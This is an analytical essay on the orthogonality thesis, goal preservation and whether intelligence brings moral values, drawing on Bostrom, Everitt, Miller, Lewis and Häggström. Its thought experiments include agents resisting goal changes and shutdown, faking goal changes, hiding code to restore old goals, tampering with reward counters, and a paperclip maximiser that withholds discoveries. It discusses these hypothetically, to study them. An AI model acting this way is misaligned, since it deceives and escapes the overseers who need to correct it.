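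The need for efficiency could also limit the range of goals. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Belrose and Pope quote, argues that keeping a machine's goal fully separate from the skills it uses to pursue it takes a lot of resources. A machine that could take on any goal immediately would need more resources than a specialised one, because it would have to retain all the knowledge that any goal might require and could not use the shortcuts that suit one task. Engineers may therefore be unable to take a machine that is brilliant at medicine and simply tell it to want paperclips. They might still be able to train another machine to want paperclips from the beginning.

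So far, the limits on what people can build have tended to favour friendly goals, or at least familiar ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested a limit that would do the opposite. Only some tractable goals might remain stable in a powerful machine that reflects on itself with limited computing power, and goals friendly to humans might not be among them. Yudkowsky, who reports the idea, warns that he may be misquoting it and says that Christiano does not consider it the most likely outcome.

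The reason would be that such a machine has to keep retraining parts of itself, and needs some way to check that the new parts still serve its goal. If the goal is a high reading on a sensor, the machine can check the sensor. But no reading can confirm that people are living well, so a machine with that goal could build up small errors each time it retrained itself. Goals about the machine's own inputs would survive, while goals about the world outside would gradually decay. This would be a case of incompleteness, and a problem for anyone hoping to build a friendly superintelligence. It might also rule out the paperclip maximiser, since paperclips are in the outside world too. The remaining machine's goal would be a high number on its paperclip counter, whether or not there were any paperclips.

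## Why might an agent keep its goal however much it learns?

The pebblesorters think that any machine that learned enough would come to want what they want. The standard mathematical model of a rational agent suggests otherwise, because learning enters it in only one place. In this model, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. With the agent's evidence e written into the formula, the expected utility of an action a is

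Σ P(o | e, a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

New evidence changes P. Nothing in the rule changes U.

### The factory and the mine

Suppose that a paperclip maximiser can afford only one project. A factory would make 1,000 paperclips for certain. A mine would yield enough metal for 5,000 if there is ore in the hill, but only enough for 100 if there isn't. The agent thinks that the chance of ore is 10 per cent, so it expects the mine to yield

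0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 590 paperclips,

and it prefers the factory.

Before building anything, it drills a test hole and brings up a red rock of a kind that is six times as likely to turn up if the hill contains ore. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the agent multiplies the odds of ore by six. The odds were 1 to 9 and are now 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40 per cent. The agent now expects the mine to yield

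0.4 × 5,000 + 0.6 × 100 = 2,060 paperclips,

so it builds the mine.

The agent has dropped one instrumental goal and taken up another. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to do this routinely, and argues only that they will keep their final goals. In this example, the agent's choice changes once the chance of ore passes about 18 per cent. But nothing it could learn would make it prefer 590 paperclips to 1,000, because no fact about the rock or anything else affects how it scores paperclips.

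We can also use the model to calculate how much a piece of knowledge is worth to the agent. Suppose that, before drilling, it could buy a survey that would reveal for certain whether there was ore. It would build the mine if there was, which has a one in ten chance, and the factory otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,400 paperclips. That is 400 more than it would expect without the survey, so it would give up as many as 400 paperclips to get it. Bostrom notes that in models like this one, information never has a negative value, but it is worth nothing if it will never affect a decision. If intelligence takes a lot of resources to maintain, an agent may prefer less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life and digests part of its own brain.

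### AIXI and its replaceable goal

The agent with the mine began with only two possibilities to consider. AIXI, the mathematical agent that Armstrong used in his defence of the thesis, applies the same rule when almost everything is unknown. At each step, AIXI acts and receives an observation together with a number, its reward. It treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, the weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then follows the plan with the highest value of

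Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V, summed over all the environments,

where V is the total reward that it would expect from the plan in that environment. As observations come in, the environments that predicted them badly lose weight.

AIXI does not know in advance what will earn a reward, so it has to find this out along with everything else, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. It learns to make paperclips or build prime heaps, whichever engineers reward, and it learns and plans by the same method in both cases.

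In both cases, however, the agent's goal is reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The designer can choose any continuous function, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the score. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any such function.

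They also describe a goal that fails the test, which amounts to having a button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Pressing it at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing it at step 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The test restricts how a goal treats time, regardless of whether the goal concerns paperclips, prime heaps or human happiness.

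So an agent could, without contradiction, combine an unlimited ability to learn with almost any goal. But AIXI shows this only for agents with unlimited computing power, and no computer can run it. A real machine has to take shortcuts, which may work for some goals and not for others.

The model also leaves out an important kind of learning, which is working out the logical consequences of what one already believes. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that probability theory assumes agents know all these consequences. AIXI could find out whether a hill contains ore, but it could never discover that 91 is 7 × 13, because it would have known this from the start. AIXI is also separate from its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it, so it never has to decide whether to rewrite its own goal.

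### Gandhi and the pill

A machine that runs on a physical computer might have to decide whether to keep its goal, U. Even if evidence never altered U directly, the machine could learn something that led it to replace U on purpose. The usual argument that it would not replace U uses the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would kill people after taking it, and he is against that now. He might be perfectly content afterwards, but he makes the choice according to the values he has before taking the pill.

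A paperclip maximiser that could rewrite itself to care about living things would expect its future self to make fewer paperclips. It would judge that future by its current utility function, so it would have a reason not to make the change. This is *goal preservation*, an agent's instrumental reason to keep its present final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that the agent would also want to stop other people from tampering with its goal. Bostrom thinks that a software agent could have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve itself, since the original's survival hardly matters if a copy with the same goal will carry on making paperclips.

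Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They imagine a chess program whose reward, between 0 and 1, depends on whether its moves are legal and whether it wins. The program enters its moves as text, and a bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future.

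A *hedonistic* agent scores each future event with whatever utility function it will have by then. Typing the command is therefore its best possible move, since everything afterwards will score 1. It might then care about nothing except staying switched on. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but does not foresee that changing itself will change how it acts. It is indifferent to the command and may ruin its own play by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees the effects of changing itself. It can tell that a program that scores 1 for any move will play bad chess, so it leaves its utility function alone.

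Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any later policy it adopts will still be optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement. Neither result is very surprising, and Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function. Their more useful finding is that goal preservation requires both foresight and the habit of judging the future by present goals. Greater intelligence should improve an agent's foresight, but there is no obvious reason why it should create the habit. A highly intelligent chess program could still change its own goal if it judged the future by the goals it would have then.

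*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. An agent that abandons its goal does not fail in this way, because it no longer has the goal. A LessWrong post of the same title adds that someone who believes an act is wrong may have a reason to avoid becoming a person who would do it, but that an argument about all rational agents cannot rely on such beliefs. This makes Gandhi a slightly misleading example, since he might refuse the pill on principle.

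A paperclip maximiser has no principles of that kind, but it still has its goal when it decides whether to rewrite itself. In the expected-utility model, the agent judges rewriting itself as it judges any other action, by how many paperclips it expects to result. The objection therefore has little force against an agent that plans ahead in this way. It has more force against a short-sighted agent that cares only about the paperclips its present action will produce, because that agent loses nothing by wanting something else tomorrow.

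### When changing the goal would serve it

Other instrumental reasons can outweigh goal preservation. Gandhi might take a pill that made him slightly less peaceful if that were the only way to prevent a war. Bostrom lists four kinds of case in which an agent might change a final goal deliberately:

- **Signalling.** If others can see the agent's goals, it may change them to make a good impression. An agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so.
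- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care what the agent wants, and it may change its goals to please them or to frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** The agent may have a final goal of becoming a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
- **Storage costs.** The paperclip maximiser that deletes its rules for unlikely shapes of paperclip is an example.

In each case, the agent changes its goal because its present utility function favours the change. Learning can still play a part, since the agent may first have to discover that the change would score higher on that function than keeping the goal.

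Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, focus on agents that depend on how others treat them. They describe a paperclip maximiser of human-level intelligence whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later, it makes its code easier to read so that people can see the change is genuine.

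Suppose the original machine has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make a million paperclips, while the rewritten one has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make half a million. The machine can expect to make 100,000 paperclips if it stays as it is, and 450,000 if it changes. A machine that wanted only paperclips would therefore choose to change, even though it would no longer want only paperclips afterwards.

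According to Miller and colleagues, most such changes would require three conditions. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of what it wants. The resulting goals can be peculiar. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might visibly give itself a hatred of green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips. In another example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that couldn't bear to receive less than $80 would probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing.

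The agent would often do better still if it could convince others that its goal had changed when it had not. It might hide a program near its code to restore the old goal later. But once its goal had really changed, it would no longer want the old one back, and would have a reason to search its code for anything its past self had hidden.

An agent that changes its goal once may change it again. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies, and both adopt a goal that gives the two products equal weight. Then a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. The allies calculate that peace would bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it approved of each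 change when it made it. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a rule against any later change that it would have rejected under its original goal. But the more control its original goal keeps over its future, the less reason its ally has to trust it.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as violations of the orthogonality thesis, because a cleverer agent will understand bargaining better and is likely to change its goal as a result. They point out that the thesis could mean that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment, or only that they are compatible in some environment. If the examples succeed, they refute only the stronger reading. Miller and colleagues accept that an agent far more powerful than anything around it could keep its original goal. Bostrom claims only that the combinations are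 possible in principle, so the weaker reading is enough for him. Still, the examples show that an agent may lose its goal without making any mistake in pursuing it.

### Four agents learn that 91 is not prime

In these cases, agents change their goals because of what they stand to gain. The pebblesorters instead expected a machine to see that 91 was wrong and stop wanting heaps of that size. Suppose four agents live among the pebblesorters and build heaps of 91, each for its own reason, and then all learn that 91 is 7 × 13.

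| Agent | Final goal | What it does after the discovery | Does learning change its final goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | As many paperclips as possible | Builds whatever heaps earn it the most paperclips | No |
| Reward maximiser | A high number on its reward counter | Builds whatever heaps its judge rewards, or takes over the counter | No |
| Agent with a goal by reference | Heaps that are "correct" in the pebblesorters' sense | Stops building heaps of 91 once it knows what "correct" means | No |
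| Human-like learner | Heaps of 91, at first | May come to want other heaps, or something else entirely | Yes |

The paperclip maximiser builds heaps of 91 pebbles because the pebblesorters give it wire in return. If they are about to learn that 91 is not prime, it will switch to heaps of 97. Otherwise it will keep building heaps of 91, and may keep the discovery to itself.

The reward maximiser also follows the pebblesorter judge who controls its counter, but it could instead seize the counter and set the number itself. Miller and colleagues discuss a machine that is supposed to pursue some goal X but finds it easier to alter the memory that records its progress. They think we should not call this a change of goal, because it shows only that we were mistaken about what its goal was. The proof about realistic agents does not rule out this behaviour. It shows that a realistic chess program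 would keep its utility function, but the program might still tamper with the chessboard software to get high rewards without winning.

The third agent's goal refers to something it hasn't yet found out. Its utility function adds 1 point for each heap that is correct in the pebblesorters' sense and subtracts 1 for each heap that isn't. So far, the agent has found two rules that fit what it has seen. Under the strict rule, only prime sizes are correct. Under the loose rule, a size is also correct if none of its prime factors is smaller than 7. The agent gives the strict rule a probability of 40 per cent and the loose rule 60 per cent.

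While the agent believes that 91 is prime, it expects a full point for a heap of 91, since both rules allow it. When it learns that 91 is 7 × 13, only the strict rule forbids the heap, and the expected score falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. That is still positive, so arithmetic alone does not stop the agent from building the heap. Then it sees the best-educated pebblesorters scattering their heaps of 91. It judges this behaviour six times as likely under the strict rule, so the probability it gives that rule rises from 40 to 80 per cent. The expected score of the heap falls to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the agent stops building heaps of 91 and starts scattering them.

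The loose rule allows 28 sizes between 2 and 100, while the strict rule allows only the 25 primes. By the time the agent is sure of the strict rule and has checked its arithmetic, it will have given up 49, 77 and 91. Learning has narrowed what it does but has not changed its final goal. If other agents with this goal had enough evidence and had not ruled out the right answer at the start, they would settle on the same sizes because they had shared a final goal from the beginning.

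The result also depends on exactly what the goal refers to. Suppose Biko had built a machine to make whatever heaps the pebblesorters approved of. It would have made heaps of 91 as long as they were popular, and might have tried to influence public opinion if that was easier than building heaps. A machine that followed the standard behind the pebblesorters' judgements could have scattered Biko's heaps centuries before anyone understood why.

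The human-like learner grew up among heaps of 91 and loves them for their own sake. Its goal does not mention primes, so discovering that 91 is not prime gives it no logical reason to stop. But the heaps may begin to look clumsy to it, and its friends may laugh at them. After a few years it may want only prime heaps, or it may have given up pebbles for music. Experience would then have changed its utility function as well as its probabilities. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

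He also warns that such cases are hard to interpret. The parent may already have had the final goal of becoming someone who cares for another person in this way. People also often don't know their final goals, so an apparent change may be a discovery about what they wanted all along. In that case they are more like the agent working out what "correct" means.

A realistic agent would try to prevent the changes that the human-like learner goes through. Everitt and colleagues point out that if such an agent's utility function changes as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that does not learn. The agent whose goal is defined by reference has no such motive, because whatever it learns about correctness helps it achieve the goal it already has. People evidently do not judge the future only by what they want now, since prospective parents seldom try to make themselves incapable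 of loving a child.

Of the four agents, only the human-like learner acquires new final goals by learning, and it is the only one the expected-utility model does not describe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they completely separate intelligence from values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The expected-utility model cannot show whether real minds separate intelligence from values, because a fixed utility function U, separate from the agent's beliefs P, is one of its assumptions.

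## Would an intelligent mind that learned what is right want to do it?

In the expected-utility model, an agent's beliefs are separate from its values, so nothing a paperclip maximiser learned about rocks or steel would stop it wanting paperclips. Some philosophers think moral knowledge is different. If cruelty is wrong as a matter of fact, and anyone who understands this wants to avoid cruelty, then a machine that kept learning would eventually stop being cruel.

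This is the most direct argument for the convergence thesis. It has three premises:

1. There are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone wants or believes.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Any agent that knows them wants to act on them.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 80 per cent, and each of the others 80 per cent if the earlier ones are true, should give all three together only about 51 per cent.

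The first premise is *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon have defended it, while J. L. Mackie thought that moral claims are meant to describe such facts but are all false. Simon Blackburn thinks that moral claims express attitudes, but Häggström reports that he is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies. So a person can care about cruelty without believing in moral facts. Whether a mind could believe in moral facts without caring about them is a separate question.

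A realist can reject the second premise. A mind that used reasoning to remove contradictions from its moral beliefs might end up with a consistent set, but there may be many consistent sets. If nothing distinguishes the true one, the set a mind reaches will depend on the beliefs it started with. Other realists reply that we can see some moral truths just by reflecting, much as we see that no bachelor can be married, and that a more intelligent mind would see more of them.

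The orthogonality thesis most clearly contradicts the third premise. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. David Hume denied that beliefs could move us in this way, and some moral realists agree with him. One of them, David Brink, argues that we can imagine an amoralist who knows what is right and doesn't care.

Many philosophers accept the milder claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has at least some motive to do it. A paperclip maximiser that never made such judgements would be consistent with this claim. The argument for convergence works only if moral knowledge motivates every possible mind, and does so strongly enough to outweigh whatever else that mind wants.

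Even if all this were true, the outcome might not be good for us. Suppose the moral truth is that only the balance of pleasure over suffering matters. Häggström cites Bostrom's point that a superintelligent machine would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other hundred billion galaxies. But people could build that compromise into a machine only if the machine did not have to follow the moral truth.

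### Hume on belief and desire

Hume wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (1996), the second of two papers defending this view, the philosopher David Lewis explains that Hume used "passions" to mean desires of every kind, including calm ones, and that reason is only the faculty that regulates belief. On this view, we use our beliefs to work out how to get what we want, but they would not move us to do anything without some desire. Sinhababu (2008) defends a strong version of this Humean theory of motivation in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*.

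Lewis's first paper, *Desire as belief* (1988), opens with a case that seems to refute Hume. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasure to work with. Meane is the opposite, but is a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. A belief about what is good seems to have overcome everything you want.

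Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold. You feel enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague, but you also have a cold desire to hire the best candidate, and this time the cold desire was stronger. This reply makes "desire" a very broad term, and a critic may suspect that Lewis would find a cold desire behind any action. Even so, the theory implies that someone who lacked the cold desire could agree that Meane was the better philosopher and still vote for Neiss without hesitation. A paperclip maximiser on the committee could also agree, but it would vote for whichever candidate would probably lead to more paperclips.

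If Hume was right, the third premise is false. Bostrom says this would support the orthogonality thesis, but he does not rely on it, because he sees three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate on their own.

The first is that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. A paperclip maximiser that learned that killing is wrong might feel some reluctance to kill, but not enough to give up any paperclips. The reluctance would then affect its choice only between plans that produced equal numbers of paperclips. Sparing people would seldom produce as many paperclips as killing them, since people use land and metal that could go into paperclips.

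Bostrom's second possibility is that a mind could become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate, which denies the second premise of the argument for convergence. The third is that someone might build a system that had nothing corresponding to human beliefs or desires but still searched very effectively for ways to reach some goal. A theory about how beliefs produce desires would not apply to such a system.

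The first possibility is the easiest to accept as a mind that could exist, but it is less convincing that such a mind would stay that way. People sometimes overcome strong aversions after long reflection, and a critic can argue that a persistent moral motive would weaken the desire for paperclips in the same way. Anyone who thinks the desire would survive has to explain why, and they usually appeal to goal preservation. A paperclip maximiser that noticed its new reluctance would have a reason to remove it before it grew.

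### Irrational but not unintelligent

Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays makes no factual mistake. When he picks a painful operation on Tuesday over a milder one on Wednesday, he knows that it will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. Parfit concluded that some preferences are irrational even when they are consistent and rest on no false belief. If Parfit was right, there is more to being rational than getting what you want. Many people who reject the orthogonality thesis go further and expect that a sufficiently intelligent man would notice that his indifference is arbitrary and lose it. But the man in Parfit's example already knows that it is arbitrary,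 and he isn't missing any facts about calendars or nerves.

His strange preference need not make him a bad planner. If he sold his anaesthetic for a penny on Monday because he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, he would pay a fortune to buy it back on Tuesday, when he was in agony. He would rather have that fortune on Wednesday and the days after, so if he is clever, he will foresee this on Monday and keep the anaesthetic. He would be protecting himself from Tuesday's pain only to save money, so his intelligence would have improved his plan without making him care about Tuesdays.

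Because Bostrom distinguishes being irrational from being unintelligent, he can allow that there may be objective moral facts, that every fully rational agent would grasp them, and that fully grasping them would always motivate an agent to act on them. An agent could still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking a faculty needed for full rationality or for understanding the moral facts. The capacity to suffer might be such a faculty. A machine that had never felt pain could know everything about how nerves work and perhaps still fail to grasp what is bad about hurting someone.

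The concession does not weaken Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis concerns intelligence in the narrow sense. So a critic cannot refute it just by showing that a paperclip maximiser would be irrational. The critic also has to show either that this irrationality would eventually damage the maximiser's planning, or that no process could produce its ability to plan without the rest of rationality.

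### If wanting something were believing it good

An opponent of Hume can say that a belief about what is good motivates action, as a desire does. One version of this view, the *desire-as-belief thesis*, holds that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that the thing is good. Lewis stated this thesis mathematically and argued that it contradicts the standard rules for changing one's mind.

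Let A be "the town builds the dam", and let G be "it would be good for the town to build the dam". Write C for the agent's credence, or degree of belief, and V for the strength of its desire on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is then

V(A) = C(G).

The equation has to hold whatever the agent comes to believe. So if the agent learns that the dam is going ahead, its desire for the dam must match its new credence in G, which is C(G | A), the credence in G given A. Lewis also assumed *invariance*, the principle that learning A does not change how much the agent values A. This seems reasonable, because V(A) is already an average over the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Putting the two together gives

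C(G) = V(A) = C(G | A).

In other words, A and G must be independent in every state of belief the agent could reach. Learning that the dam is going ahead must never change how likely the agent thinks it is that the dam is a good idea.

An agent can easily start in such a state. Suppose it thinks the four combinations in the table are equally likely. Its credence that the dam is good is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 given that the town builds the dam. Then a journalist whom the agent trusts completely says that this council rejects only good ideas. So if the town doesn't build the dam, the dam would have been good, which means that at least one of A and G is true.

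| Combination | Credence before the remark | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|
| Built and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built but not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built but good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built and not good | 1/4 | 0 |

The dam is good in two of the three remaining cases, so the agent's credence in G is now 2/3. But it is good in only one of the two cases where the town builds it, so the credence in G given A is still 1/2. The desire-as-belief thesis therefore implies that the agent should want the dam to degree 2/3 now and to degree 1/2 once it learns the dam will be built, but invariance requires the two degrees to be equal.

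Other remarks cause the same problem. If the journalist had said that nothing good ever gets built in this town, the credence in G would be 1/3 overall and 0 given A. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain that Lewis's original 1988 proof also covers evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain. They add that requiring desire only to come close to belief does not help, because the gap can be large. Lewis thought the rules for updating beliefs were too secure to give up, so he rejected the desire-as-belief thesis.

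### What survives of Lewis's argument

Most of the criticism is aimed at invariance. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, agree that the thesis, invariance and a correlation between A and G cannot all be true, but argue that we have no reason to insist on invariance when A and G are correlated. They give an example in which what someone expects to be true affects which standard they would like to be correct. An athlete who is poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump hopes that the high jump counts for more in judging an athlete. On learning that they would do well in the 100 metres after all, the athlete might hope for the opposite.

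Bradley and List also describe an agent for whom the thesis and invariance are both true. It separates purely factual questions, such as how many fish the dam would kill, from purely evaluative ones, such as how much a fish's death matters, and treats the answers as independent. Factual discoveries therefore don't change its evaluative beliefs, and no contradiction arises. The journalist's remark caused trouble because it mixed the two kinds of question.

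This rescue does little to support the convergence thesis. The agent's desires follow its beliefs about what is good, as Hume's opponents wanted. But it could learn all of physics and biology without changing its mind about how much a fish matters, because it treats those subjects as irrelevant to that question. It would change its basic values only if it had evidence about value itself, and a defender of the thesis would have to say what such evidence is and why every intelligent agent would come across it.

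*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that invariance conflicts with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of desirability, which Lewis used. Jeffrey measures desirability roughly by how welcome a piece of news would be, and something already certain is no longer news. As the agent becomes surer of the dam, its desire for the dam therefore approaches the fixed value that the theory gives to anything certain, whether or not anyone has thought about ethics. But the paper also shows that giving up invariance does not save the simplest version of the thesis, in which things are either good or not good, with nothing in between.

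That version was rather crude, because it ignored how good a thing might be. Suppose that one dam is certain to be slightly good, with a value of 1, while another has a 70 per cent chance of being slightly good and a 30 per cent chance of being very good, with a value of 10. The agent is certain that both are good, so under the simple thesis it should want them equally. But the second dam's expected goodness is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, and a sensible agent would prefer it. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. He argues that this is consistent with decision theory, and that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it.

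Hájek and Pettit offer another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. Lewis assumed that the proposition G stays the same while the agent's beliefs change. But if "the dam is good" means something like "I approve of the dam", its meaning depends on the agent's state of mind and can change with it, so the proof no longer applies. Lewis had anticipated this reply and called it too easy a victory for any opponent of Hume to celebrate. The reply would not support the convergence thesis, because if "good" meant "what I approve of", a paperclip maximiser and a saint could both want exactly what they believed to be good and still share no goals.

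A less relativistic version of this reply concerns the word "right". Perhaps the right option for an agent is the one it should expect to do the most good given what it believes, where goodness is the same for everyone. Agents with different evidence would then mean different things by "the right option for me", but they could all be aiming at the same good. Lewis's proof does not rule this out, so it does not refute everyone who thinks that moral beliefs can motivate.

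A successful version of the desire-as-belief thesis would not refute Bostrom either. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that the thesis describes rational agents, and that ordinary people violate it all the time. Even a follower of Hume can accept that a rational person's desires should match their beliefs about value. A mind whose desires did not match its beliefs about value would be irrational in the same way as Parfit's man, but it might plan just as well as he does.

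### One kind of intelligence or two?

Bostrom's narrow definition protects the orthogonality thesis from these objections, but some philosophers think it creates a problem elsewhere. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument with two premises: superintelligent AI may arrive and escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say the first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers everything humans can think about, while the second concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. If "intelligence" has different meanings in the two premises, the argument's conclusion does not follow from them.

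A superintelligence in the general sense would surpass us at almost everything, including ethics. Müller and Cannon imagine one whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose it would realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they never suppose it would realise that killing everyone is bad. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the machine thoughts about how to win but not about ethics.

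Häggström replies that the machine could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, but its conclusion would depend on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad is false, all else being equal, and a more intelligent machine should be less likely to believe it.

But this reply gives "bad" a meaning that hardly anyone intends. Häggström does better when he supposes that "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", which has nothing to do with Go. The machine could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Commandments. It would then have learned something true about them, but its goal is to win at Go, and so far it has no reason to care.

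Müller and Cannon could answer that an intelligent machine would also reflect on whether winning at Go was worth caring about. Häggström agrees that it might, but expects that goal preservation would nearly always stop it from changing its mind. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors raised a similar objection with him about paperclips, asking why such a clever machine could not see that protecting ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason could never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

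Häggström later admitted that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which believers in the Tall Order deny. So neither side can settle the dispute by describing the machine. But Häggström does show that Müller and Cannon need all three premises of the argument for convergence, and that a machine's ability to think about ethics doesn't establish any of them.

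The charge of equivocation is therefore weaker than it looks. To escape human control, a machine would need to understand people, including their moral views, well enough to predict and persuade them, but it would not need to share those views. The abilities it needs are all useful for pursuing a goal, so they fall under instrumental intelligence.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object to the narrow definition for a different reason. They regard it as a choice that reflects people's values, and point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. They ask whether we would prefer a machine with that ability, which might refuse a bad assignment, to a completely obedient one. This is a good question for anyone deciding what to build, but changing the definition would not change what a paperclip maximiser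 could do.

Häggström also describes a middle ground, which he credits to Armstrong. If a machine revises its final goal as it reflects, the orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it would always settle on the same one. Between these, there might be a moderate number of goals it could settle on. Designers could not then choose any goal they liked, but they could try to give the machine a starting goal that would develop into a good one. It is also possible that the machine's goal would never settle.

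### Does education make people better?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the more practical objection that if you believe intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, you cannot regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. He finds it odd that the paperclip maximiser in the usual story would master human moral philosophy to deceive us but never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that such a machine is possible and denies only that its possibility is obvious.

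Aaronson knows that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but he thinks most of them were second-rate scholars who resented better ones, and he treats the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. His claim is about a tendency, so a few brilliant villains would not refute it. Even if the tendency is real, it would be poor evidence about machines, because education works on people who already care about some others and dislike being inconsistent, and much of it is deliberate moral training. Similarly, the better-educated pebblesorters built better heaps because they had cared about correct heaps from the start.

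A related argument compares moral knowledge with mathematical knowledge. We don't expect a superintelligent machine to be bad at calculus or to deny evolution. We can imagine a brilliant reasoner with one such blind spot, but that doesn't mean we should expect one. If general intelligence brings knowledge of mathematics, which we cannot see or touch, why wouldn't it bring moral knowledge too?

One answer is that a machine built to make paperclips would tend to lose its mistakes about calculus, through training and its own efforts at improvement, because they would make its bridges fall down and its factories produce fewer paperclips. Mistakes about what people believe to be right would also reduce its output, since it would predict their behaviour badly. But a mistake about what really is right would not reduce the number of paperclips it made. The pressures that make a machine good at mathematics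 would therefore not make it good at ethics, unless moral insight comes with some other ability that it needs.

An intelligent mind that learned what is right might also want to do it. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other, and cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, people who lack moral concern also tend to reason worse about other things. But this evidence comes from human brains, in which one injury or abnormality can affect several abilities at once, and another kind of mind could be built differently.

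The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligence might become ethical because of how it gets its goals. Nobody can write down a complicated goal in full, so the machine would have to learn it, which in effect means reasoning about what its own goals should be. Petersen thinks such a machine would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning about what it wants could turn into reasoning about what everyone wants.

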